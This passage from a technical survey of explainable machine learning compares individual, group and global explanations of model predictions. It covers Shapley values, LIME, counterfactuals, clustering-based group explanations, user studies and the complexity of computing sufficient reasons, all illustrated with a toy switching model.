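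The input above makes the problem look worse than it usually is in this model. x3 outranks x1 only if its absolute value is more than three times as large, which happens for one input in six. Picking the two features with the largest exact Shapley values among x1 to x5 would give features the model uses about 80% of the time. Amoukou and Brunel report only 41% for Shapley values on this model and 53% for LIME. Their theorem can't explain a figure as low as 41%, so the estimation or the scoring probably contributed.

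### The reply that every explanation is a contrast

Defenders of Shapley values can accept the whole derivation but deny that it reveals an error. According to Merrick and Taly, an attribution explains a prediction in contrast to a set of reference cases, so the same input has many correct explanations, and the person asking should choose the reference cases deliberately. If software gives a student's essay a B+, the useful comparison is with essays that received an A−, not with all essays. Merrick and Taly also prove that, when absent features are drawn independently of the known ones, the Shapley values for a set of references are the average of the values from comparing the case with each reference separately.

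| Compared with | Average output | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Inputs with x6 negative | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs with x6 positive | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.60 |
| The same input with x6 = 0.5 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.20 |

The first row is the mean of the second and third, so the 0.20 for x3 comes entirely from the comparison with inputs whose x6 is positive. The 0.20 makes sense as an answer to "Why 0.4, when the average is 0?" High values of x3 and x4 are a reason to expect a high output until one learns that x6 is negative, and the −0.30 then cancels most of what they added.

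The reply also works for contrasts that people ask about. Merrick and Taly examined a high-income borrower whom a lending model had rejected. When the borrower was compared with all applications, credit score, income and debt ratio each received an attribution of 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applications only, they received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, and the number of recently opened accounts received 0.11. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) instead uses the case's own counterfactuals as the references. According to *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023), this is better than ordinary SHAP at identifying the features that would change the decision. In the switching model, comparing the refused input with the version that has x1 = x2 = 0.5 attributes −0.3 to each of those two features and 0 to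 the others.

Using the whole population as the background leaves two other questions unanswered. The first is which features the model uses for this case. x3 should get a zero here, but its Shapley value is positive. The second is what would happen if the applicant changed something. Raising x3 from 0.8 to 1 leaves the output at 0.4, but it raises the Shapley value of x3 to 0.25 and lowers that of x6 to −0.35. An applicant who took the positive value for x3 as advice to raise it would waste her effort. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) adds that the average output may be a poor standard of comparison even for the contrast itself, because it may be an output that no possible case has.

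The second row of the table shows what the model uses here. But we can choose that row's background only if we already know that the model switches at x6 = 0, which is the kind of thing an explanation is supposed to reveal.

### What an outsider can infer from one explanation

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation tells us about a model once we know its prediction. They compare the set of functions that would have returned the same prediction with the smaller set that would also have produced the same explanation. They call an explanation informative only if the second set is less complex, measured by how well its functions can fit random labels. Without limits on the model, SHAP values for decision trees fail this test, as do gradients and counterfactuals for differentiable functions. SHAP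 values pass if the trees are shallow, and gradients can pass if the developer also vouches that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations of single predictions are meaningless without such extra assurances, and doubt that these explanations would satisfy Article 86. That conclusion is too strong for counterfactuals. The paper's criterion concerns what people can infer about the function as a whole, but an applicant who learns that raising x1 and x2 to 0.5 would secure the loan can use that fact without knowing anything about other inputs. The conclusion holds much better for an auditor who hopes to reconstruct a model's behaviour from scattered explanations.

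Outsiders also struggle to check whether the explanations are true. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) shows that the smaller the region an explanation covers, the more data an auditor needs. With many features, typical regions are so small that an auditor who sees only decisions and explanations often can't check the explanations at all. The paper recommends giving auditors more access to the model.

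### Explanations that change from run to run

LIME and most SHAP estimates rely on random samples, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME's weighting of the samples to make it fairly robust to this noise, but Amoukou and Brunel cite several later studies in which repeated runs gave different results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME in a comparison on synthetic data.

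LIME's explanations depend on its settings as well as on chance. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on German credit data with 1,000 applicants and 20 features. When they halved LIME's kernel width from the value given by a common rule of thumb, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. The same feature could therefore appear to help an applicant at one width and hurt her at the other.

Merrick and Taly measured the sampling error of Shapley values for a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. With 100 random reference cases, the estimated contribution of the hour of the day was −10 rentals, with a 95% interval from −36 to 15. Using the whole test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. The official software at the time warned users against using more than 100 references. In the switching model, the exact values are 0.15 for x1 and 0.20 for x3, but estimates from 100 references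 would rank x1 above x3 in nearly one run in five.

Merrick and Taly found another problem in the same prediction, one that adding references can't fix. The hour's average attribution was only 3 rentals, yet the hour had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the comparisons with single references. Its attributions were positive against some references and negative against others, so they mostly cancelled in the average. This is aggregation bias within the explanation of a single case. To address it, Merrick and Taly clustered the references by the attributions they produce and reported one average per cluster.

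Small changes to the input can also alter an explanation sharply, which is not always a fault. If x6 moves from −0.01 to 0.01 while x1 to x4 stay the same, the Shapley value of x3 jumps from 0.20 to 0.60 and the output jumps from 0.4 to 1.6, so a faithful explanation has to change. If x1 to x4 are all 0.2, the same change in x6 leaves the output at 0.4, but the attributions still change because the model has switched formulas. It is therefore reasonable to expect an explanation to stay stable under small changes only where the model behaves the same way on both inputs.

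### Choosing which explanations to read

Even when explanations are perfectly stable, there can be too many to take in. A lender that explained 10,000 decisions from a six-feature model would produce 60,000 attributions, more than anyone could keep in mind. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the reader's patience as a budget of B explanations and use a procedure called SP-LIME to choose which cases to show.

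SP-LIME first explains all n cases and records the absolute size of each coefficient as Wᵢⱼ, for case i and feature j. For text, the importance of feature j is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so words that appear in many explanations count for more. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of all features that have a non-zero coefficient in at least one of those cases. SP-LIME then repeatedly adds the case that increases coverage most, until the set has B cases. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, but this greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

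People learned from explanations chosen this way. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between two versions of the newsgroup classifier. The version that was more accurate on the original test set (94.0% against 88.6%) was less accurate on new web pages about religion (57.3% against 69.0%). Most workers who saw explanations picked the version that generalised better, and more often with SP-LIME's cases than with random ones. In a smaller experiment, they showed 27 graduate students a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. After the students saw explanations, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered twice about the same images, so part of the change may come from seeing the images again.

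In the switching model, SP-LIME works well if every explanation contains only the two features in use. With B = 2, it picks one case from each side of x6 = 0 and covers x1 to x4. But if the explanations are Shapley values, or LIME coefficients from a wide kernel with no limit on K, almost every case has non-zero entries for all four features. One case then covers all four, and the choice of the second is arbitrary. Coverage also ignores signs. In the model that returns x2 or −x2 depending on the sign of x1, a case from either side covers x2, so SP-LIME can reach full coverage without showing that the effect reverses. Even when it picks one case from each side, the reader doesn't learn which of the other cases each explanation represents.

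## The case for explaining groups

The main argument for group explanations is that a few of them, each with a stated range, can be more faithful than one explanation and easier to read than thousands. Two formulas, each with a condition on x6, describe the switching model completely, so a reader knows which to use for a new input. A single linear formula fits neither side of x6 = 0. A thousand individual explanations would repeat each formula about 500 times and leave the reader to work out where it stops applying.

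Explaining groups only works if many cases share an explanation, and there is some evidence that they do. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) builds on the observation that an explanation of one case often fits neighbouring cases nearly as well as their own explanations do. The method starts with hundreds of simple models, each fitted near one case, and selects a few that together approximate the black box on as many cases as possible. On many problems, five were enough to keep the fidelity of the full set.

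The search is greedy, like SP-LIME's, but it counts the cases that a set of explanations predicts correctly, while SP-LIME counts the features that appear in the explanations. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula x1 + x2 covers about 53% of the switching model's inputs, and adding x3 + x4 covers the rest. Counting cases also helps when a feature's effect reverses. In the model that returns x2 or −x2 depending on the sign of x1, each formula covers only about half of the inputs, so the search adds both.

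### Questions that are already about groups

Many people who use a model already have a group in mind. In *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer*, Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek (2023) study models that estimate the probability that a shot becomes a goal. A coach learns little from an explanation of one shot, and a single explanation covering all the shots in the data isn't specific to the coach's team. Cavus and colleagues therefore average SHAP values over the shots of one team or player. They cite similar work that averages over wounds on the same part of the body, or over air quality predictions for the same city.

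Dairy farmers asked for something similar when they tried a model that predicts mastitis, an inflammation of the udder. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren, Keane and colleagues, 2023) reports that farmers often see the model flag several similar cows at once. Ordinary counterfactuals would give each cow a different target, such as a white blood-cell count of 19 for one and 74 for another. A group counterfactual gives all of them the same target, say 54. The farmers expected this to tell them more about patterns of illness in the herd and help them decide how to treat it.

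To find such a target, Warren and colleagues take a case and its nearest neighbours with the same prediction, generate a counterfactual for each, and find the features that change most often. They then take values of those features from cases with the opposite prediction, try them on every member of the group, and keep the values that reverse the most predictions. In the lending example, where the switching model has to return at least 1, setting x1 and x2 to 0.5 each works for every refused applicant with a negative x6 and for nobody else. But the shared target can be poor advice for an individual member. An applicant with x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.1 only needs to raise either feature by 0.1, but to meet the group's target she would have to raise x2 by 0.4 and lower x1 by 0.3.

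Some of these methods also have to be rerun when a new member joins the group. *Optimal Transport Group Counterfactual Explanations* proposes learning a single map that sends any member to its own counterfactual while keeping the total change across the group small.

### Groups fixed in advance and groups found in the data

Some groups exist before anyone looks at the model, such as a team, a herd, or the groups that law, medicine and policy define, like patients with one diagnosis or applicants from one region. Explaining the model's predictions for such a group requires no clustering because its members are already known, and the explanation answers the question that somebody asked.

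However, the model may treat a group's members very differently. Suppose a positive x5 marks applicants from one region. The switching model applies each of its two formulas to half of them, so their average LOCO scores are the same as for all inputs. The regional explanation therefore has the same aggregation bias as the global one.

One way to avoid the bias is to find where the model's behaviour changes inside the group. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) does this for decision trees, with groups that the user defines by conditions. In its example, a tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warmth from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. If a user asks about all cups in a room at −10 degrees, the answer is that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. For other kinds of model, the method needs a surrogate tree that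 closely matches the model's predictions.

Another strategy is to train a new model on the group's data alone and explain that model. Cavus and colleagues list this as one of three strategies, but they chose to average explanations of the original model instead. A model trained only on one team's shots may learn something different from the original, so its explanation may not be true of the model that people use.

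An algorithm can instead look for groups in the data that the model treats alike. These groups may not correspond to anything that people recognise, but sometimes they do. In *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020) applied their method to pump failures at 2,500 wells. It separated two groups of pumps of the same type, and experts pointed out that the groups had different manufacturers.

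The method fits a linear explanation θᵢ near each case i, as LIME does, and adds a penalty

β × Σ wᵢⱼ ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖,

summed over pairs of cases, for explanations that differ. With β = 0 every case has its own explanation. As β grows, explanations merge into groups and eventually into a single one. The weights wᵢⱼ let the user bring in groups fixed in advance, because a high weight pulls two cases together and a weight of zero removes the pull. MUSE, with its clinician-chosen features, is another compromise.

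### How many explanations are enough

Meng and colleagues describe global explanations as the most concise and individual explanations as the most faithful. How much each extra explanation improves faithfulness depends on the model. In the switching model, going from one linear formula to two raises R² from 0.5 to 1, and a third adds nothing. For a model that returns x² for a single feature uniform on [−1, 1], the best straight line over the whole range has an R² of 0. Splitting the range into two equal parts and fitting a line to each raises R² to 0.94, and using three parts raises it to 0.99. Two is therefore the right number of groups for the switching model, but the number for x² depends on how much error the reader will accept.

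A high score is also less impressive if the explanation for each case is chosen after seeing the output. Seppäläinen and colleagues measure the error of a set of explanations by matching each case with whichever explanation fits its output best. By that measure, the two statements "the output is 2/3" and "the output is −2/3" would account for two thirds of the switching model's variance, more than the best linear surrogate does, even though neither includes a feature. Explanations fitted around real cases will usually contain more information than these statements, but a reader still needs a way to choose between them before seeing the output.

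Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Group Explainability Through Local Approximation*, measured the trade-off with an algorithm called GROUX. In three steps, it builds a predictor out of readable models, one per group, rather than explaining an existing black box.

1. Approximate each feature by a series of straight segments, and replace each value with the slope and intercept of its segment. Cases on similar segments are meant to end up in the same group.
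2. Cluster the encoded cases. The algorithm first clusters the cases of each class separately and then merges these clusters, so that each group contains the classes in roughly their overall proportions.
3. Fit a logistic regression to each group, using the original features. The coefficients are the group's explanation.

Setzu and colleagues ran GROUX ten times on each of 11 data sets. The table gives averages for four settings of the initial number of clusters per class.

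| Initial clusters per class | Group models | AUC inside the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.4 | 0.784 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 0.810 |
| 20 | 22.8 | 0.862 |
| 50 | 57.8 | 0.891 |

The paper's figures for AUC are identical to those for balanced accuracy, the share of correct predictions averaged over the two classes. Calculating AUC from yes-or-no predictions instead of probabilities produces this match, so the 0.784 means about 78% correct. Going from 3.4 to 5.6 models adds 2.6 percentage points, while the last 35 models add only 2.9 in total. A reader would have to study 17 times as many models for a total gain of about 11 points.

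These figures show how well each model predicts recorded outcomes in its own group. To predict a new case, GROUX first assigns it to the group with the nearest centre. Averaged over all settings, the AUC is then only 0.628, compared with about 0.84 inside the groups, probably because the clustering uses the cases' labels, which a new case doesn't have. Clear descriptions of the groups would at least let a reader check the assignment, but GROUX doesn't provide any.

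Ordinary readable models did better on average, with 0.674 for a single logistic regression and 0.670 for a decision tree. Setzu and colleagues conclude that GROUX generally does worse than other interpretable global models but can beat them with careful tuning. With the best setting for each data set, GROUX reached 0.729 and the decision tree 0.717. This small lead may not be real, because GROUX was tried with 24 combinations of settings and the tree with four. The paper describes no separate data for choosing the settings, so GROUX had more chances to get a good score by luck.

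### Do people understand the model better?

Warren and colleagues tested group counterfactuals on 207 people in *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually* (2024). Participants had to guess whether a model would predict that a person earned more than $50,000. In training, they guessed about 40 people, in eight sets of five similar people, and after each guess they saw the model's prediction and a counterfactual. One group of participants saw a separate counterfactual for each person. A second saw counterfactuals with a common target for each set, and a third saw the same kind plus a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. All participants then guessed about 40 new people without help.

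| Explanations in training | Participants | Correct guesses about new people |
|---|---|---|
| Individual counterfactuals | 68 | 81.6% |
| Group counterfactuals | 70 | 83.9% |
| Group counterfactuals with hint | 69 | 83.2% |

The type of explanation had no significant main effect. The gap of 2.3 points between the first two rows has a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 5.5 points. Warren and colleagues did find a significant trend when they tested for accuracy rising from the first condition to the third, and describe the improvements as "modest but definite". But average accuracy was slightly lower with the hint than without it, which doesn't fit that order. People in all three conditions did better in the second phase than in the first. Since nobody trained without explanations, practice and feedback could account for the improvement.

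The test may have given group explanations too little opportunity to improve accuracy. Participants already guessed about 80% correctly during training, which left little room to improve, and the five members of a set appeared in random order among the other cases. In training, accuracy was higher for sets whose members appeared close together, most clearly with the hint. But the pattern also appeared with individual counterfactuals, and eight sets are too few to rule out chance.

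Another kind of test measures whether people can find out where a model fails. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied Domino and PlaneSpot, two algorithms that search for groups of similar images on which a model makes many errors. They showed the groups, with 20 images from each, to 15 computer science students. The students had to describe where an object detector fails, for example on "broccoli on pizza". Johnson and colleagues then looked for other images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than on images of the same object in general.

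The researchers found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. Students' descriptions were correct 35% of the time when they saw a random selection of the model's errors, 49% with PlaneSpot and 73% with Domino. Only Domino's improvement over the random selection was statistically significant. Domino therefore helped students form true beliefs about the model, though more than a quarter of their beliefs were still false.

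The students also disagreed about what they saw. Three students described each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups the algorithms found. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as all descriptions of the algorithms' groups.

The evidence on counterfactual rules for groups is more limited. Warren and colleagues describe a method by Rawal and Lakkaraju that summarises what members of a chosen group, such as foreign workers, would have to change to get a loan. In a study with 21 people, the summaries helped developers detect bias, but Warren and colleagues question whether the sample was large enough.

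None of these experiments compares group explanations with both individual and global ones. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews whether people benefit when global explanations are added to individual ones. This helped in some studies where people had to use data to judge a prediction, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. In studies where they could check the prediction by reading a text, the added explanations only increased their workload. Group explanations may well follow the same pattern, but that is a guess.

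### Stereotypes

A group explanation becomes a stereotype when someone applies an average to a member it doesn't fit. Among inputs with negative x6, the average LOCO score of x1 is 1/3, but only about 18% have a score within 0.1 of that. The formula x1 + x2 is exact for all of these inputs. A lender who must give an applicant specific reasons could therefore use the formula, but not the average score. For real models, such a formula should be reported with its average error, and preferably also its error for the members it fits worst.

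It is easy to speculate about the members of a group that has no clear boundary. In one run on census data, GROUX found three groups with average ages of 35.8, 38.7 and 44.8. Education had an importance of 0.471 in the youngest group, 0.156 in the middle one and 0.018 in the oldest. Setzu and colleagues suggest that people in the middle group are unlikely to climb the career ladder and that those in the oldest are probably managers already. But the features they list don't include occupation, and the average ages of the two younger groups are less than three years apart.

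The way an algorithm selects cases can also make a group seem more prone to errors than it is. Domino and PlaneSpot look for errors, so they may show a user the few snowy photographs in which the detector missed a stop sign and leave out the many in which it found one. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is why neat groups so often led to false descriptions. They propose testing a description on other members of the group before acting on it.

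### Noise in large and small groups

Averaging over similar cases removes some of the run-to-run noise in individual explanations. Meng and colleagues compare this to how an ensemble averages out its models' errors. If the errors are independent, the error of an average over n cases shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so averaging 100 cases cuts it to a tenth. But the errors are not independent if every SHAP estimate uses the same 100 reference cases, because an unrepresentative sample shifts the SHAP values of all cases in the group in similar ways.

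Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors either. With the whole population as background, the exact Shapley values of x3 among inputs with negative x6 have an average size of 0.125, compared with 0.375 for x1. The model doesn't use x3 for any of these inputs, but averaging over more of them won't bring the 0.125 closer to zero.

Small groups lose most of the benefit because their estimates are noisy. In a group of 1,000 inputs with negative x6, the estimated LOCO score of x1 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.02 around 1/3. Splitting these inputs at random into 50 groups of 20 increases the margin in each group to about 0.13. The lowest estimate would typically be around 0.18 and the highest around 0.48. The model would seem to rely on x1 to very different degrees across the groups, although the same formula applies to all of them. An algorithm that searches for groups with different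 explanations can return groups that differ only because of such noise, so it is safer to estimate the explanations again on fresh data.

To test a claim about the function f, an analyst can often run the model on more inputs from the same region. A small group is then as easy to measure as a large one, if the extra inputs are realistic. This doesn't work for claims about the world. A hospital with 20 patients who have a rare condition has only 20 outcomes to learn from. It can report a wide interval, or merge these patients with a larger group and accept some aggregation bias.

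## Which scope is easier to compute

For the kind of explanation it studies, *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows mathematically that explaining one prediction is easier than explaining the whole model when the model is linear, but not when it is a decision tree or neural network. One might expect a single prediction to be easier to explain in every case, because the explanation has to hold for only one input.

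Their explanations are sets of features, not scores. A set of features is a sufficient reason for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values determines the output, whatever values the others take. In the switching model, {x1, x2, x6} is a sufficient reason for the output of 0.4 at the input (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, any, −0.5). A global sufficient reason is a set that is sufficient at every input. For the switching model, it has to contain every feature except x5, because each of the others affects the output at some inputs.

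A contrastive reason is a set of features that can change the output while all the others stay the same. At the input above, {x6} is a contrastive reason and {x3} is not. A set is sufficient exactly when the features outside it do not form a contrastive reason.

### Polynomial, NP-complete and coNP-complete

Complexity theory describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size in the worst case. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that size, such as the cube. Trying every subset of features takes far longer because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets, and 30 features have over a billion.

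A yes-or-no problem is in NP if a short piece of evidence lets us verify a "yes" in polynomial time. "Does this tree have a sufficient reason of at most three features for this input?" is in NP, because we can quickly check any proposed set. A problem is in coNP if the same holds for a "no". "Is this set of features sufficient at every input?" is in coNP, because two inputs that agree on those features but have different outputs prove that the set is not sufficient.

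The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield one for every problem in NP. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP in the same sense. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems, and most researchers believe that none exists.

### Linear models, trees and networks

Bassan, Amir and Katz work with yes-or-no features and outputs, but say many of their results also apply to numbers. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a model has a sufficient reason with at most k features.

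| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

The class Σ₂ᵖ contains both NP and coNP, and most researchers believe it is strictly larger. The problem for a single input of a neural network is in this class because there are exponentially many sets to try, and checking even one of them is coNP-complete.

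A linear classifier adds up the weights of the features that are present and returns "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. For one input, we can calculate how far changing each feature could push the total towards the other decision. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we fix features at their current values one by one, starting with those that could push the total furthest, until the remaining features together can't reverse the decision.

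An explanation that covers all inputs has no current values to start from. A set of features fails if some combination of their values brings the total so close to the threshold that the remaining features can change the decision. Deciding whether some combination of weights adds up to a total in a narrow range is a form of the subset-sum problem, which Bassan, Amir and Katz use to prove that the task is hard. They see this as support for Molnar's remark that a linear model's weights may help to interpret single decisions but not its global behaviour. However, the proof of hardness depends on weights with many digits. If the weights are whole numbers of moderate size, we can solve the problem quickly by tabulating the totals they can reach.

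### Why the whole model has only one minimal set

The order reverses for trees and networks because a single prediction can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient reasons, which are sets of features that settle the output and from which no feature can be dropped. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" when at least 10 of 20 features are present, and all 20 are. Any ten of them settle the output, so there are 184,756 minimal sufficient reasons. These are all the same size, but in general the sizes differ, and an algorithm looking for the smallest may have to search through a vast number of candidates.

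For all inputs together, there is only one minimal sufficient set of features. This is because if S and T are both global sufficient reasons, so is the set of features they share. If two inputs x and z agree on the shared features, a third input can have x's values on S and z's values on T. It has the same output as x because they agree on S, and the same output as z because they agree on T. So x and z have the same output, which means the shared features are sufficient. Two different minimal sets can't exist, since their overlap would be a smaller sufficient set.

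This makes the search simple. It starts with all the features, checks each one once, and drops it if the remaining features are sufficient without it. The order of the checks doesn't affect the final set. For a decision tree, each check compares pairs of leaves and takes polynomial time. For a neural network, each check is still coNP-complete, but network verification software can attempt it.

Bassan, Amir and Katz also connect the two scopes through hitting sets. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. A global sufficient reason must hit every contrastive reason of every input, because otherwise changing features outside it could change some output. The smallest hitting set is therefore the smallest global sufficient reason. In their example, the contrastive reasons are {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}, and they give {2,4} as the smallest hitting set.

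The three sets can't be the complete list, because {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} hit all of them just as {2,4} does, which would contradict the uniqueness result. If changing features 1 and 2 together changes the output, we can change them one after the other, and one of the two steps must change it. Feature 1 or feature 2 is then a contrastive reason by itself, at the input where that step starts. A complete list always includes such single features, and every hitting set must contain them. If they are {2} and {4}, the only smallest hitting set is {2,4}. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard in general (at least as hard as any problem in NP), but not when single features determine it.

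Trees and networks show the same reversal when we ask whether a feature is redundant, meaning that no minimal sufficient reason contains it. For a tree, this question is coNP-complete for one input but takes polynomial time for all inputs together. The reversal disappears for trees if a reader accepts any minimal reason instead of the smallest. Dropping features one at a time then finds a reason in polynomial time for a single input too, but the result depends on the order in which features are dropped and may be longer than necessary.

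### Reasons that hold with high probability

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) replaces certainty with a probability. Some features keep their values in x, and the others are drawn at random from the distribution of inputs that match x on the fixed features. The set of fixed features is good enough for x if the output stays the same with at least a chosen probability. The global version averages this probability over all inputs. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) calls the probability the relevance of the set.

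For a single input, fixing an extra feature can lower the relevance. Suppose we only care whether the switching model's output is positive, as it is at (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, any, −0.5). If we fix x3 and x4, the output is always positive when x6 is positive and positive half the time when x6 is negative, so the relevance is 0.75. If we also fix x6 at −0.5, x3 and x4 no longer matter and the relevance drops to 0.5. An algorithm that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop too early, because dropping any one feature may take the relevance below the threshold even though dropping two together would not.

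The average relevance over all inputs is monotone, meaning it never falls when we fix another feature. Fixing a set of features groups the inputs into cells whose members share those values. If a fraction p of a cell has a positive output, the outputs of two random members have the same sign with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another feature splits the cell, and because this function is convex in p, its average over the parts is at least its value for the whole cell. In the switching model, average relevance rises from 0.625 for {x3, x4} to 0.75 when x6 is also fixed.

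Because of this property, dropping features one at a time again ends at a minimal set. Bassan, Huang and Katz show that finding such a set for the whole model takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, while finding one for a single input is NP-hard. If the distribution is a finite data set, the global task takes polynomial time for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time, including neural networks.

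The minimal set is no longer unique, though. At a threshold of 0.75, the switching model has three: {x1, x2, x6}, {x3, x4, x6} and {x1, x2, x3, x4}. The relevance of {x1, x2, x6} also has an aggregation bias, because it averages a relevance of 1 when x6 is negative with 0.5 when x6 is positive.

Another weakness of the result for data sets is that a feature the model never uses can count as a perfect global explanation. In a table of 1,000 random inputs to the switching model, no two rows have the same x5, so fixing x5 leaves a single row and {x5} counts as a perfect explanation. Sorting the values into a few bins helps, but a combination of several features can still single out most rows.

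Bassan, Huang and Katz also prove that adding features greedily produces a global set whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest possible, while no such guarantee is possible for one input unless P = NP. They assume that the features are independent and that the distribution is a data set. Taken literally, these assumptions require a table with every combination of the values that occur, or over a million rows for 20 yes-or-no features.

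### Features that matter only together

Greedy selection can miss features that are useful only in combination. In the model that returns x2 or −x2 depending on the sign of x1, neither feature alone helps predict the sign of the output, but the two together determine it. Koriche and Bounia designed an algorithm that finds such combinations when the features are independent and each has finitely many values.

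They code the outputs as +1 and −1 and write the classifier as a weighted sum of terms, each involving some of the features. The squared weights add up to 1. The relevance of a set of features is ½(1 + w), where w is the sum of the squared weights of the terms that involve only features in the set. If both outputs are equally common, w is the share of variance that the set explains, which is the quantity that Shapley effects divide up.

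1. Run the model on pairs of inputs that share some feature values, and use the results to find the terms with large weights. The search discards whole families of terms whose estimated total is small.
2. Drop the features that contribute little to terms of at most k features.
3. Calculate the relevance of every set of at most k remaining features and return the best.

The user can choose a margin ε and a confidence level, and the relevance of the result is within ε of the best possible with that confidence. If k, ε and the maximum number of values per feature are fixed, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, but it rises steeply with k.

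Koriche and Bounia tested their algorithm on artificial classifiers where only the full set of hidden features helps. It found the best set in all 130 runs, while greedy selection found it in 7 of the 120 runs with at least two hidden features. They also trained small neural networks on nine real data sets, after converting every feature to a yes-or-no value. Their algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and greedy selection in 211. On the five data sets they describe in most detail, their algorithm found it in 138 of 150 runs and greedy selection in 110.

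The new algorithm improved only slightly on greedy selection on real data. Greedy selection always came within 0.018 of the best relevance and took less than a second. The new algorithm came within 0.004 but took 4 to 41 minutes for sets of five features. The guarantee was also loose in these tests, because ε was 0.35 and relevance can only vary between 0.5 and 1.

### Easy to compute, hard to use

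Bassan, Huang and Katz point out that strict global reasons often contain nearly every feature. For the classifier that needs 10 of 20 features, the only global sufficient reason is all 20, from which a reader learns only that every feature can affect the output. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting variables.

Even a short set of features can leave the explanation incomplete. For a network trained on German credit data, the best three features had a relevance of about 0.75. They were whether the applicant had no checking account, whether the loan ran for more than 18 months and whether savings were below 100. The set doesn't show which of the eight combinations of answers lead to a bad rating, so a reader would still need an explanation for each group.

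Bassan, Amir and Katz call a model more interpretable at the scope where its explanations are easier to compute. This is a narrow meaning that doesn't cover how easily a person can understand the model. We can compute a global sufficient reason for a tree with 10,000 leaves in polynomial time, but nobody could take in the whole tree. A linear classifier with five weights is easy to read, although the corresponding problem for linear classifiers in general is coNP-complete.

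Which scope is easier also depends on the kind of explanation. For neural networks, checking whether a feature is necessary is easy at one input, because we only have to flip the feature, but coNP-complete for all inputs. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) uses "global" for patterns of feature values that guarantee or rule out a class, and reports that most of the explanation problems it studies are NP-hard in general. *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (2025) notes that patterns guaranteeing a class had not yet been studied systematically. In the switching model, the pattern "x1 and x2 positive, x6 negative" guarantees a positive output, but it covers only one group of inputs.

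For Shapley values, the choice of background can affect the difficulty of computation more than the scope does. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows that if absent features take their values from a single reference case, global values are at least as hard to compute as individual ones. For decision trees, both can then be computed in polynomial time. But if absent features take their values only from cases in a data set that match the known features, even individual values for a decision tree are NP-hard to compute. Marzouk and colleagues define a feature's global value as the average of its signed individual values. In the switching model, with the whole population as background, this average is 0 for every feature.

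### The same task for a region

Finding the smallest set of features that determines the output throughout a region appears to be an open problem in general, but the arguments above cover some cases. If the region is a box, with a separate range for each feature, the proof of uniqueness works unchanged, because combining feature values from two inputs in the box gives another input in the box. In the region where x6 is negative, the minimal set is {x1, x2}. This is smaller than the set for a single input or for the whole model, because the region already fixes the sign of x6.

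For other regions, the mixed input may lie outside the region. If we add x7 and keep only inputs where it equals x6, there are two minimal sets, one with x6 and one with x7. If the region is a list of cases, finding the smallest set is NP-hard even for a very simple model. Suppose a classifier returns "no" only when every feature is absent, and the group contains the case with no features and three others, with features {1,2}, {2,3,4} and {4,5,6}. A sufficient set must distinguish the first case from each of the others, so it must include at least one feature from each of these three sets. The sets {2,4}, {1,4}, {2,5} and {2,6} are equally good answers. We can turn any hitting-set problem into a group in this way.

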